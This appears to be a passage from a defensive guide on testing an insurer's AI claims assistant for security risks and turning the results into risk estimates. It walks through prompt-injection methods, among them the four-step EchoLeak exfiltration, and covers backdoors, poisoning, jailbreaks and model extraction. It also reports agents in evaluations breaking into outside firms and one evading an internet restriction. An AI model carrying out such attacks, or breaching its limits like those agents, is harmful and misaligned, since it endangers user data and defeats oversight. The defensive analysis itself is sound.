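The model's behaviour still has to be tested because some decisions must be left to the model. The assistant needs to write to claimants, and no simple rule can recognise every reply that contains a detail it shouldn't. Microsoft (2025) describes using both kinds of protection in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*. The company marks untrusted text so the model can distinguish it from instructions, and runs a detector for planted instructions. It also limits access to data,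 asks users for consent and blocks known ways of getting data out. The marking and the detector make an attack less likely to work, while the limits and blocks restrict what a successful attack can achieve.

When deciding what to rely on, the insurer can follow the advice of Bullwinkel and colleagues to assume that a model given untrusted input can produce any output and will reveal any private information in the input. This assumption is sensible for design because a system that stays safe under it doesn't depend on how often the model refuses, but it is too pessimistic as a prediction of an average day.

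### The fields of a usable finding

Testers need to start the record of a test before the first attempt, because some facts are very hard to recover later. If a supplier retires the model, for instance, nobody can repeat the test to find out what was missing from the notes. OWASP's *AI security testing* instead places the documentation of vulnerabilities after the tests, as part of a risk assessment.

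| Field | What to record for R-07 | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| System and model version | The release of the assistant and the exact version of the rented model | Whether the result applies to the system now in use |
| Settings | The model's instructions, its randomness setting and the tools switched on | Whether a later test is comparable |
| Attacker's access | Can send email, has no account | How many people could attempt the attack |
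| Goal | Get one customer's record to an outside mailbox | Which register entry the result belongs to, and what counts as success |
| Attempts and successes | Both numbers, for each version of the invoice | The success rate and how uncertain it is |
| How success was judged | The record arrived in the testers' mailbox | How many errors the count may contain |
| Harm reached | Which data left, and about how many customers | The size of the loss |
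| Controls active | Any filters, limits or approvals in place | Whether the result describes inherent or residual risk |

Testers can easily neglect to record which controls were active. They sometimes switch off a filter, reasonably, to see how the model behaves without it. But if they don't record this, a risk manager may mistake the result for residual risk and rate R-07 too high. Failing to record that a filter was on is more dangerous. If the filter stopped every attempt and the testers report only that the attack failed, somebody may later remove the filter because it slows the assistant down, believing that the model can resist the attack without it.

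The harm field should record how far the attack got. If a model follows an instruction to send a file but has no working email tool, nothing leaks, but the attempt still shows that the model will comply. The testers should count such attempts separately as partial successes. If they record only complete successes, the insurer can't tell whether an attack failed at the model or at the email tool, so it won't know which control to strengthen.

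Failed attacks need the same fields as successful ones. SC Media points out that a report organised by vulnerability may not show an auditor which boundaries the testers checked. If the insurer's report has no finding about the document search, the search may have withstood the attacks, or the testers may never have tried it. A tester who checks an AISVS requirement can cite it in the finding. OWASP recommends including the version, as in v1.0-C9.4.3, because the numbering can change between releases.

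The insurer should keep the raw evidence as well as the recorded fields. Srivastava's list includes prompts, responses, requests between programs, logs and configuration. If the insurer later changes its definition of a successful attack, it can re-mark the old transcripts and count the successes again. It can't do this from a summary such as "prompt injection: high", nor can it turn that summary into a likelihood.

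### Errors by automated judges

For the invoice attack on R-07, the testers can count successes by checking a mailbox. Other goals require judgement. If the assistant paraphrases part of one claimant's medical history in a reply to another, someone has to read the reply to recognise the leak. When there are thousands of replies, testers usually use a language model to judge them. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that model judges work well on simple tasks, such as spotting hate speech, and less reliably in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity.

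A judge can miss a real success or count a failure as a success. Let *p* be the true success rate, *s* the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. The reported rate *q* is then, on average:

*q* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*

In an invented test of 1,000 attempts, the attack really works 20 times. The judge recognises 90% of the successes and wrongly marks 3% of the failures as successes. It therefore counts 18 real successes and about 29 false ones, for a total of 47. The report will give a success rate of 4.7% when the true rate is 2%. A judge that seems accurate has more than doubled the result because failures far outnumber successes.

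A retest with the same judge can mislead the insurer again. If a new control stops the attack completely, the judge will still count about 30 of the 1,000 failed attempts as successes. The insurer would see the count fall from 47 to 30 and conclude that its control works only some of the time. When an attack is very effective, the judge undercounts successes instead. If 500 of the 1,000 attempts work, it will count about 465.

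People can correct much of this by checking some of the judge's work. In the first test, they could read all 47 marked successes and remove the false ones. They would also need to read a random sample of the 953 marked failures, since the missed successes are among them. With estimates of *s* and *f*, the testers can also solve the equation for the true rate:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

The correction is unreliable if *f* is close to *q*, because a small error in *f* then causes a large error in *p*. For rare attacks, a check that needs no judge is better. Testers can put a unique made-up number in each fictitious customer record and search the assistant's outgoing messages for it. This will miss a paraphrase but produce almost no false alarms. The attacker's instructions may also manipulate the judge, because they appear in the transcript it reads. A finding should therefore name the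 judge and its version, and give the results of any human checks.

### Testing as a risk to register

Testing an agent can cause the harm it is meant to measure. If the claims assistant's test copy still has access to the real email service, a successful attack will send a real email. Testers may expose real customer files to a contractor or the supplier of the judge model, leave a malicious invoice in the document store, or forget to switch a filter back on. The insurer should enter this risk in its register and assign it an owner before testing begins, as it would for any other risk.

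In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that models under test had reached outside organisations' systems. One of these incidents began on 11 July, when agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations going back to April. The company disclosed a fourth incident in September.

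As its first precautions, OpenAI suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, one of its agents got around a restriction on internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a wider pause on training, evaluating and running its most capable models with tools.

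These tests involved some of the most capable models in existence, and several were designed to measure hacking ability. An insurer checking whether its assistant obeys instructions in an invoice faces a much smaller risk, but it could easily assume without checking that its test environment is isolated. Before sending the first invoice, its testers should try to reach an outside address from the test copy and confirm that the network blocks the attempt. The plan for R-07 already uses a fictitious customer and a mailbox the testers control, and they should also disconnect the payment service from real money. Someone who isn't running the test should watch the network traffic and have the authority to stop the test. The insurer should also decide in advance who will call an outside organisation if something gets out.

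## Vulnerabilities found in deployed AI systems

Researchers and attackers have found many weaknesses in AI products that companies use, and the insurer's testers can use these findings to decide where to look. The location of a weakness largely determines who can fix it. A company can replace faulty software with a corrected version, but it usually has to redesign an application to fix a weakness in how the application connects a model to data and tools. Only a model's developer can do much about a weakness in the model itself. Tampered data and components are harder to deal with, because the tampering may have happened at a supplier months before anyone at the company saw them.

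### Flaws in ordinary software

An AI product depends on libraries, servers and databases that have the same sorts of bugs as other software. Many known bugs have an identifier in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that scanners rely on heavily.

CVE-2025-32434 is a flaw in PyTorch, a widely used library for building and running models. PyTorch has a setting that should load only the model's numbers from a pickle file and refuse any instructions. In versions up to 2.5.1, a specially made file could run code on the machine that loaded it even with this setting on. The maintainers scored the flaw 9.3 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard severity scale from 0 to 10, and fixed it in version 2.6.0. Any company that had listed the setting in its risk register was relying on a control that a malicious file could bypass, and testing the model's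 answers would not have revealed the problem.

LMDeploy, a toolkit for running models on a server, had a flaw in its image loader. When a user gave the server a web address for a picture, the server fetched whatever was there, so an attacker could supply an address inside the company's own network that outsiders can't reach. The flaw, CVE-2026-33626, affects versions 0.12.0 and earlier that handle images. The first attempt to exploit it on a decoy server belonging to Sysdig, a security company, came 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory was published in April 2026. The attacker used the image loader to search the internal network for other services and to contact the Amazon service that gives cloud servers their credentials.

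### Where model, data and tools meet

Indirect prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a form that expects a name or an address, and the database runs it. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately. Jason Soroko of the security firm Sectigo says in an article by ReversingLabs, a software security company, that language models have no equivalent. Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's list of the main risks in language-model applications, says in the same article that people were wrong to expect, at first, that enough care would prevent prompt injection.

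Respan, a vendor of AI monitoring tools, points out that an agent with a memory may also carry a planted instruction into later sessions. For example, if the claims assistant kept notes on each claimant, an instruction copied into those notes would remain after someone deleted the invoice.

The harm an injection can do depends largely on the system's excessive agency. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* lists the main causes of excessive agency as excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy. The claims assistant has all three, because its email tool can send to any address, its search covers every customer's file, and nobody approves what it sends.

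Larry Maccherone of Lumenize disagrees with cutting permissions. He told ReversingLabs that a restricted agent will be worse at finding and closing its own security gaps. He also argues that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance, since the agent generates it afresh each time. This second argument is a reasonable objection to long lists of forbidden behaviour. It has less force against a simple limit on permissions, because the insurer can stop the assistant from emailing strangers without predicting what it will try.

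Unsafe output handling occurs when another program uses a model's output without checking that it is safe. A program might run the output as code, or an email client might display it as a web page and automatically load any image it links to. Loading an image sends a request to its address, and an attacker who can influence that address can hide data in it.

Leaks across retrieval boundaries come from the way many assistants search documents. The software converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings, and returns the passages closest to the question. Closeness depends on the topic, regardless of who may read the passage. SC Media reports OWASP's warning that one customer of a shared system may be able to infer information about another's documents even though both have to log in. For instance, a system might find the ten closest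 passages in everybody's files and then remove those the user may not see. A user who gets two results back can work out that eight close matches belong to other people. Filtering before the search, as with the Cedar rules described earlier, avoids this.

An attacker may also be able to read text that the application adds to the model's input but hides from the user, such as its instructions and the descriptions of its tools. This exposure is often harmless by itself, but if the claims assistant's instructions mention the £500 limit, a fraudster who extracts them knows to ask for £499. According to SC Media, OWASP advises keeping passwords out of this hidden text and never relying on it alone to enforce a rule.

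### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails, documents and chats. In January 2025 Aim Labs, a security research group, reported to Microsoft that an outsider could steal some of this information by sending an email. The flaw became known as EchoLeak and has the identifier CVE-2025-32711. The attack worked in four steps:

1. The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions for the model. The employee didn't have to open it or click on anything.
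2. The employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question. Copilot searched for relevant material and retrieved the attacker's email along with internal documents. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* explains that a very long email, which the system splits into many pieces, was more likely to turn up in such a search.
3. The model followed the instructions and put sensitive information from the internal material into a web address in its answer.
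4. The employee's software requested that address automatically, which delivered the information to the attacker.

Copilot respects each employee's permissions, but these did not prevent the theft because the model followed a stranger's instructions while working for an employee who was entitled to read the documents. Aim Labs named this class of flaw "LLM Scope Violation", according to Field Effect, a security company. Microsoft also restricted the sites from which an answer could load content, but the attack bypassed that restriction.

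Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25212 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot* (2025) lists a CVSS score of 9.3 and the ratings behind it. The attack works over a network, is not complex, and requires neither an account nor any action by the victim. It has a high impact on confidentiality, a low impact on data integrity and none on availability. These ratings describe the product, so the score would be the same for a firm whose Copilot could read only non-sensitive files.

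Microsoft fixed the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and made it public in June. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reports no evidence of malicious use and says customers had nothing to install. A company that follows CVE announcements would have learned of the flaw about five months after Microsoft did, and only after it had been fixed.

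The fix closed this route through this product, but *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. In Willison's view, the danger arises whenever a system combines access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. The diagram of the claims assistant showed the same combination, and sending data out would be easier because the assistant can send email, whereas EchoLeak needed a trick with web addresses.

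### Two flaws in tools for building agents

LangChain is a popular toolkit for building applications and agents on language models. CVE-2025-68664, a flaw in its core library, let attackers use prompt injection to attack the server. Programs often convert an object in memory into text so they can store or send it, and rebuild the object later. LangChain marked its own converted objects with a label but did not neutralise the same label in ordinary data. An attacker could plant text that made the model include the label in the technical fields that accompany its answer. When LangChain converted and rebuilt those fields, it treated the attacker's data as one of its own objects.

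Inside Job (2026), a security blog, describes the result as arbitrary code execution. LangChain's advisory focuses more on the theft of secrets, such as passwords stored in the server's settings, and probably better reflects the risk most users faced. The flaw scored 9.3, the same as EchoLeak. LangChain fixed it in December 2025 in versions 1.2.5 and 0.3.81, which neutralise the label and restrict which objects the library will rebuild. An attacker may still be able to make the model produce the label in an updated system, but the library no longer acts on it.

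Flowise lets people build agents by connecting boxes on a screen. One box connects an agent to outside tools, using settings that the user pastes in. Flowise ran part of those settings as program code without checking it, so anyone able to submit settings could run commands on the server and access everything the server could, including the agents' credentials. The flaw, CVE-2025-59528, has the maximum CVSS score of 10. Flowise fixed it in version 3.0.6 in September 2025, but it still appeared in OWASP's review of incidents from the first quarter of 2026, which Claw Times summarises.

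The Flowise attack did not require injection, and a better-behaved model would not have prevented it. An insurer that tested only its agent's replies would have missed this flaw, the worst in the system.

### Weaknesses of the model itself

A jailbreak is text that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Developers teach refusal with examples, so a request in an unusual form may be too different from those examples to trigger a refusal. The attacker is normally the user, whereas in indirect prompt injection the attacker is a third party and the user may be the victim. A jailbroken chatbot usually produces only text, but a claimant might get the claims assistant to ignore a rule about which repairs the policy covers and approve a payment.

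Models can also reveal memorised data. Training adjusts a model to predict the next piece of text, and storing a passage that appears many times in the training data is an efficient way to predict it. Someone who supplies the beginning of the passage may then get the rest word for word. This would matter to the insurer if it trained a model on old claims. Customer files that the assistant only reads while it works don't become part of the model.

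In an evasion attack, somebody makes small changes to an input so that a model misclassifies it. A claimant might alter a photograph so that a model trained to spot reused pictures accepts it as new. Changes too small to see can be enough because there are so many pixels. Let *L* be the model's error on a picture with *n* pixels, and let *gᵢ* be the rate at which *L* rises as pixel *i* changes. For small changes *δᵢ*:

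*L*(*x* + *δ*) ≈ *L*(*x*) + Σ *gᵢδᵢ*

An attacker who may change each pixel by at most *ε* does best by changing every pixel by *ε* in whichever direction raises the error. That adds *ε* Σ|*gᵢ*| to the error, or *εmn* if every slope has the same size *m*. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically add or subtract only about *εm*√*n*. With a million pixels, the chosen changes are about a thousand times as effective as random ones. The gradient-based attacks mentioned earlier work this way. An attacker without the model's internal numbers can estimate the slopes from many queries, or work them out on a similar model and hope the picture fools both.

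Model extraction means copying a model by sending it queries and studying its outputs. A simple pricing formula with *d* inputs, price = *w₁x₁* + … + *w_dx_d* + *b*, can be copied with *d* + 1 queries. Setting every input to zero gives *b*, and setting one input at a time to 1 gives *b* plus that input's weight. A formula with 20 inputs therefore takes 21 queries, provided the system accepts such inputs and returns exact prices. An attacker can copy a language model less exactly, by collecting many of its answers and training an imitation on them. A fraudster with a copy of an insurer's fraud detector could practise evading it without sending the insurer anything. Limits on the number of requests make copying slower and more expensive.

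### Poisoned data and components

Poisoning means tampering with what a model learns from or reads. An attacker who can add examples to the training data might plant a backdoor, which makes the model behave normally except when a particular phrase appears. Ordinary tests rarely detect backdoors, because a tester who doesn't know the phrase could send the assistant thousands of invoices without using it and see nothing wrong.

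Poisoning the documents that an assistant searches is much easier than influencing its training. One false document may be enough if the search returns it for the right question. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) notes that an instruction planted in a document store affects every later interaction that reads it. The insurer can remove a poisoned document once it finds it, but it may have to retrain a poisoned model or restore an older version.

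Components can also be compromised before they are installed. In the OWASP list, the supply chain includes third-party models, training data and adapters (small files that modify a model's behaviour) as well as conventional software packages. A scanner will detect a package that somebody has already reported as malicious, but it probably won't detect an altered adapter, because the file contains only numbers and nothing in it looks wrong. The insurer therefore needs to record where each component came from and use a checksum, a short code computed from the file, to confirm that its copy matches the one the supplier published. The checksum detects a change made in transit, but not one made before the supplier computed the code.

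### The OWASP ranking for 2026

The most widely used ranking of these weaknesses is the Top 10 for Large Language Model (LLM) Applications. OWASP (2026) released the latest edition in August. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement, but this time the project also used 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Programs sorted the 6,639 incidents (86%) that had enough detail. The practitioners' vote still counted for 75% of the ranking and the incidents for 25%. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), the project leaders didn't want one noisy year of data to overturn practitioners' judgement.

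According to DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026), the document also arranges the ten risks in rings, with entry points on the outside, amplifiers in the middle and impacts at the centre.

| 2026 | Risk | 2025 | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Entry point |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Impact |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | Amplifier |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Entry point |
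| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Entry point |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Impact |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Impact |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7, as system prompt leakage | Amplifier |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Amplifier |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Amplifier |

Unbounded consumption means that a system does unlimited expensive work on request, so an attacker can run up a large bill or slow the service for everyone else. It rose four places, the biggest climb on the list. Excessive agency rose three, and its vote was in line with the incident data. Misinformation rose two places because it ranked near the top in the incident data, although voters put it near the bottom. Programs now act on model output without a person reading it first, so a wrong answer can lead directly to a wrong action. Improper output handling fell five places. Advait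 Patel, who leads another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that it fell because the other risks had become more urgent. The LangChain flaw belongs in this category, so it is still worth testing for despite its low rank.

The rings are more useful than the ranks for a risk register. Impacts correspond to register entries, entry points to the attacks that testers try, and amplifiers to the permissions and connections that controls can limit. R-07 is a case of sensitive information disclosure. The invoice attack causes it through prompt injection, and excessive agency makes the damage so large. Giving each of these three its own entry would gain the insurer nothing and might lead it to count the same loss three times.

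### Why prompt injection stays first

Prompt injection stayed first overall, which is surprising because incidents carried a quarter of the weight and it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. If OWASP had averaged the ranks, prompt injection would have scored at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, since it came first in the vote and at best eleventh on incidents. A risk that came second on both would have scored 2 and finished ahead of it. If OWASP averaged scores instead, prompt injection could stay ahead of a rival only if its lead in the vote was more than a third of its shortfall on incidents. The voters must therefore have put it far ahead, unless the project leaders also allowed for the missing incidents.

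OWASP attributes the missing incidents to a "defense effect", meaning that companies work hard to block prompt injection, so few successful attacks reach a public database. EchoLeak fits this account, since researchers found the flaw and Microsoft fixed it before any known theft. But companies also spend heavily to protect sensitive information, and incidents in that category roughly match the voters' fears. Wilson himself says that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them, which is hard to reconcile with defences that stop nearly everything. The explanation is also difficult to test without a count of blocked attempts, because a low number of successful attacks could mean either that the defences are good or that few people are attacking.

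Under-reporting certainly lowers the count. A company that discovers a manipulated agent may have no duty to tell anyone, except perhaps a regulator and the people whose data it lost. In Europe, a new reporting duty for manufacturers took effect on 11 September 2026, but Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, describes it as aimed at something other than excessive agency. Under-reporting should lower the counts for every risk, however, so it could explain the low rank of prompt injection only if companies reported a smaller share of injections than of other failures.

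Missing logs could have that effect. If the claims assistant emailed a customer's file to a stranger, the mail log would show an authorised program sending an ordinary message. Investigators would need the text the model read just before sending the email, which many systems don't keep. Without that text, in this case the invoice, they couldn't distinguish an attack from a mistyped address. They would correctly record a data leak and leave the cause blank. OWASP's programs set aside 1,075 incidents that lacked enough detail, and some of those may well have been injections. Others may be among the 6,639, classified under the harm they caused.

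Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, define AI incidents as events that harm individuals or society, so an entry in an incident database starts with the harm and may not record the technique behind it. Vulnerability databases have a different bias because they mostly collect flaws in published software. One typical entry concerns a function in TensorFlow, a library for building models, that crashes if it receives a number in the wrong format. Prompt injection will rank low in a collection with many entries like that, however common it is in practice.

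Some databases of AI security incidents include weaknesses that have never harmed anyone. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* is a public collection similar to OWASP's, although there is no evidence that OWASP used it. It accepts real break-ins, but also disclosed vulnerabilities, attacks demonstrated by researchers and reproducible findings by red teams. It also has an entry for each type of attack built into the testing tool Garak. EchoLeak would count as an incident under this definition, although it has no known victims. A total from such a collection measures how much people have published about a weakness, which is a poor basis for estimating how often a company will suffer from it.

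The experts may also be wrong. Many of the people who vote on such a list work on prompt injection or sell protection against it, and people tend to overrate the importance of what they work on. The same voters apparently underrated misinformation. However, prompt injection keeps working when researchers try it, including in large trials, and no known method prevents it completely. The voters may also have been ranking how bad the problem could become, while the incidents show what has gone wrong so far.

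Missing logs and the bias of the databases probably explain more of the gap than OWASP's account does. Each would leave injections in particular uncounted, and neither depends on defences being better than Wilson thinks they are. The evidence isn't enough to determine how much the experts overrate the risk. The insurer can gather better evidence by keeping the text that the assistant reads and counting how many incoming emails contain planted instructions, including those that fail. After a year, it would have some idea how often people try the attack on its system. Neither first place on a list nor a scarcity of public incidents can replace the workshop's score of 2 out of 5 for R-07.

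### Which weaknesses receive CVE identifiers

Software vendors and other organisations authorised by the CVE programme assign CVE identifiers. An identifier normally belongs to a specific flaw in a product used outside the organisation that made it, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw and check whether they have it. This works well for flaws in PyTorch and Flowise, but badly for weaknesses that depend on how one company set up its system or that are present to some degree in every language model.

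| Weakness | CVE identifier | Example for the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in a published library or server | Usually | The outdated program that opens attachments |
| Prompt injection with a proven route through a commercial product | Sometimes, as with EchoLeak | A leak through an assistant bought from a supplier |
| Prompt injection in a system the company built for itself | Almost never | The instruction hidden in a repair invoice |
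| Excessive permissions chosen by the customer | Usually not | Email to any address without approval |
| Jailbreaks, memorised data, evasion and extraction | Usually not | A claimant who talks the model out of a rule |
| Poisoned data or a malicious component | Sometimes for a software package, rarely for data | A false document in the assistant's search store |

Many companies subscribe to a CVE feed, a regularly updated list of new identifiers, and compare it automatically with their software. If the insurer filled its register this way, the register would include the outdated attachment program and might include several high-scoring flaws in software the assistant barely uses. R-07 would have no findings, because the hidden instruction, the broad search and the unrestricted email have no identifiers. A manager reading the register could easily conclude that the attachment program was the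 assistant's main problem.

The feed would also omit attacks in which AI is the attacker's tool. Between late December 2025 and January 2026, attackers used Anthropic's Claude to help break into Mexican government agencies, exposing about 150 gigabytes of tax and voter data. Claw Times reports that OWASP's review classifies the case partly as excessive agency. That label describes the attackers' use of Claude and is of little help to the agencies, whose own systems failed. The case gives an organisation in their position a reason to reconsider the likelihood of ordinary break-ins already in its register.

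Reviews of real cases can fill some of the gap. OWASP publishes one each quarter, and the edition for July to September 2026 matches its cases to the Top 10 and to a separate list for agents, with CVE identifiers where they exist. The agent list matters to the insurer because the project leaders consider the Top 10 alone insufficient for a model that uses tools and sets events in motion. The insurer should include the year with any category code it copies into its register, because LLM06 meant excessive agency in 2025 but means unbounded consumption in 2026.

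The insurer can get more from a CVE entry if it looks beyond the affected product. When EchoLeak appeared in the feed, a company without Copilot would have dismissed it as irrelevant, and a company with Copilot would have marked it as fixed. Either might have had another assistant that read outside email, could search private files and could send data out. Each should have checked for one and added the EchoLeak route to the test plan of any it found.

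## From test results to likelihood and loss

The insurer's testers sent 400 invoices with hidden instructions to a copy of the claims assistant, and 6 of them got the fictitious customer record into the testers' mailbox. (All the insurer's figures are invented.) The attack success rate, which is the chance that one malicious email works, is therefore 1.5%. The likelihood of R-07 also depends on how many malicious emails arrive, because it is the chance that customer data leaves the company within a year. If someone entered 1.5% as that likelihood, the risk would look smaller than before the test, since the workshop's score of 2 stands for a yearly probability between 5% and 20%.

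### From one email to one year

Six successes are few enough for luck to matter. Another 400 invoices might easily produce 3 successes, or 10. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true rate, using a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of tests. For *n* attempts with an observed success rate *r*, and with *z* = 1.96, the limits of the Wilson interval are:

[*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

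For 6 successes in 400 attempts, the Wilson interval runs from about 0.7% to 3.2%. The simpler formula in most textbooks can give a lower limit below zero when a test has only one or two successes, so Wilson's is better for attacks that rarely succeed.

An attacker can also send more than one email. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At a success rate of 1.5% per attempt, that probability is 53% for 50 attempts and 95% for 200.

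The insurer then needs to estimate how many campaigns it will face in a year, where a campaign is one attacker's series of attempts. It assumes two campaigns of 50 attempts each. It also assumes that each successful campaign costs £80,000, including the investigation, help for the affected customers and any fine. The expected yearly loss is:

campaigns per year × chance that a campaign succeeds × loss per success = 2 × 0.53 × £80,000 ≈ £85,000

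The £85,000 is an average, and no single year would cost that amount. With exactly two campaigns in a year, the insurer has a 22% chance of losing nothing, a 50% chance of losing £80,000 and a 28% chance of losing £160,000. The chance of at least one leak is 78%, about fifty times the success rate per email. If campaigns instead arrive at random and average two a year, some years will have none, and the chance of at least one leak falls to about 65%.

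This calculation counts one loss per campaign, however many of the 50 emails work. This is reasonable if the attacker stops after getting a file or the insurer notices the leak. An attacker who kept going and took new files each time would succeed 1.5 times a year on average (1.5% of 100 emails), and the expected annual loss would be £120,000.

### Comparing two controls

Suppose a better model halves the success rate per attempt to 0.75%. A campaign of 50 attempts then succeeds 31% of the time, and the expected loss falls to about £50,000. The loss falls by less than half because the attacker can keep trying. Halving the rate helps even less against an attacker who makes 200 attempts, whose chance of success only falls from 95% to 78%.

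The insurer could instead keep the model and let the assistant send mail only to the customer's registered address. The model would follow hidden instructions as often as before, but a stranger would no longer receive the file. The insurer estimates that this would cut the loss per successful attack to £5,000, which would bring the expected loss to about £5,300. A better model alone would achieve the same reduction only if the attack success rate fell to about one in 1,500.

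The £5,000 is an estimate too. A dishonest claimant could still have somebody else's details sent to their own registered address, so the loss per success doesn't fall to zero. If one email could carry hundreds of customers' files, £5,000 would be much too low.

### What a clean retest still allows

Suppose the insurer changes the assistant, the testers send another 400 invoices, and none of them works. The attack may still work occasionally, because 400 failures in a row can happen by luck. The usual upper limit is the rate at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

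(1 − *p*)^400 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.75%

When a retest has no successful attacks, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation of the upper limit on the success rate at 95% confidence. Here that limit is 0.75%, so we can't rule out, at that confidence level, that the change only halved the success rate. At a rate of 0.75%, an attacker who makes 200 attempts would still succeed 78% of the time, and the expected loss from two 50-attempt campaigns would still be £50,000.

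The true rate is probably well below the limit. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) avoids estimates of exactly zero by adding half a success to the count and one to the number of attempts. For the retest, this gives 0.5/401, or about 0.12%, and an expected loss of about £10,000. The insurer could reasonably use £10,000 as its estimate and £50,000 as its upper limit, but it has no basis for using zero.

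Stronger claims require far more test attempts. To show with 95% confidence that a 50-attempt campaign would succeed less than 5% of the time, the testers would need about 2,900 attempts without a success, about 58 times as many as they expect from the attacker.

The same limit applies to a supplier's results. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios the company tested. If those scenarios are a random sample, this result is still consistent with attacks working in up to about 2.3% of the scenarios the model will encounter.

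### Success rates in large public trials

The insurer's 1.5% is of the same order as the rates in the largest public trials, although those trials measured something slightly different. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports on the biggest of them, which Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran in March and April 2025. The UK government's AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored it. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models. The organisers set up 44 simulated deployments, each with tools for the agent and a specific harm for the attacker to cause, such as the disclosure of another patient's medical records. Automated judges marked the attempts, and experts from the institute were available to review appeals.

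Every model failed repeatedly on all of the target behaviours. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded, a rate of 3.4% per attempt. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) gives an average success rate of 12.7% because it divides successes by user sessions, which presumably often contained several attempts. If the insurer used 12.7% as the rate per attempt, it would calculate that a 50-attempt campaign succeeds 99.9% of the time, compared with about 83% at the 3.4% rate.

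*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) recommends defining exactly what a success rate measures before comparing it with another. It also points out that some red teaming only aims to show that a failure is possible. A red team that finds one way to steal a file after a week of work has found something important, but the insurer can't use "one success in a week" as a rate in the formula.

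The next trial is closer to R-07 because it consisted entirely of indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 people on 13 models. Of these, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. To succeed, an attacker had to make the agent take a harmful action and keep its final reply from revealing what had happened.

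The attackers could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A stranger emailing an insurer would know much less, so Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound "rather than real-world attack frequencies". For R-07, however, the rule about concealment lowers the estimate, because a leak still counts if the assistant mentions it. The most resistant models took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts but hid it in only 24% to 46% of those cases, so counting only hidden attacks understates the number of leaks by a factor of two to four.

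Newer models vary just as widely. Anthropic reports a 2.0% chance of at least one success within 15 attempts for Opus 5 and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in figures reproduced by Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The setting can matter even more than the model. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Opus 4.6 failed all 200 times in a restricted coding environment, while a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface. An insurer could use such figures to choose a model, but it needs its own 400 invoices to estimate *p* for the claims assistant.

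### Repeated attempts are not independent

The formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* assumes every attempt has the same chance of working. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan benchmark results that can test this assumption. One strong attack worked 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and a hundred 63%. The formula's prediction is fairly close for ten attempts, at 38%, but far too high for a hundred, at 99%. Presumably some goals were much harder than others, so attackers reached the easy ones within a few attempts and kept failing at the rest.

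The same thing could happen with the invoices. Suppose the testers had written 20 versions, sent each one 20 times, and got all six successes from a single version. The overall rate would still be 1.5%, but that version would have worked 30% of the time and the others would never have worked. If those were the true rates, an attacker who picked one version at random and sent it 50 times would succeed about 5% of the time, and the expected loss would be about £8,000. An attacker who spread the 50 attempts evenly across all 20 versions would send the working version two or three times and succeed 51% to 66% of the time. The insurer therefore needs the results for each version as well as the total.

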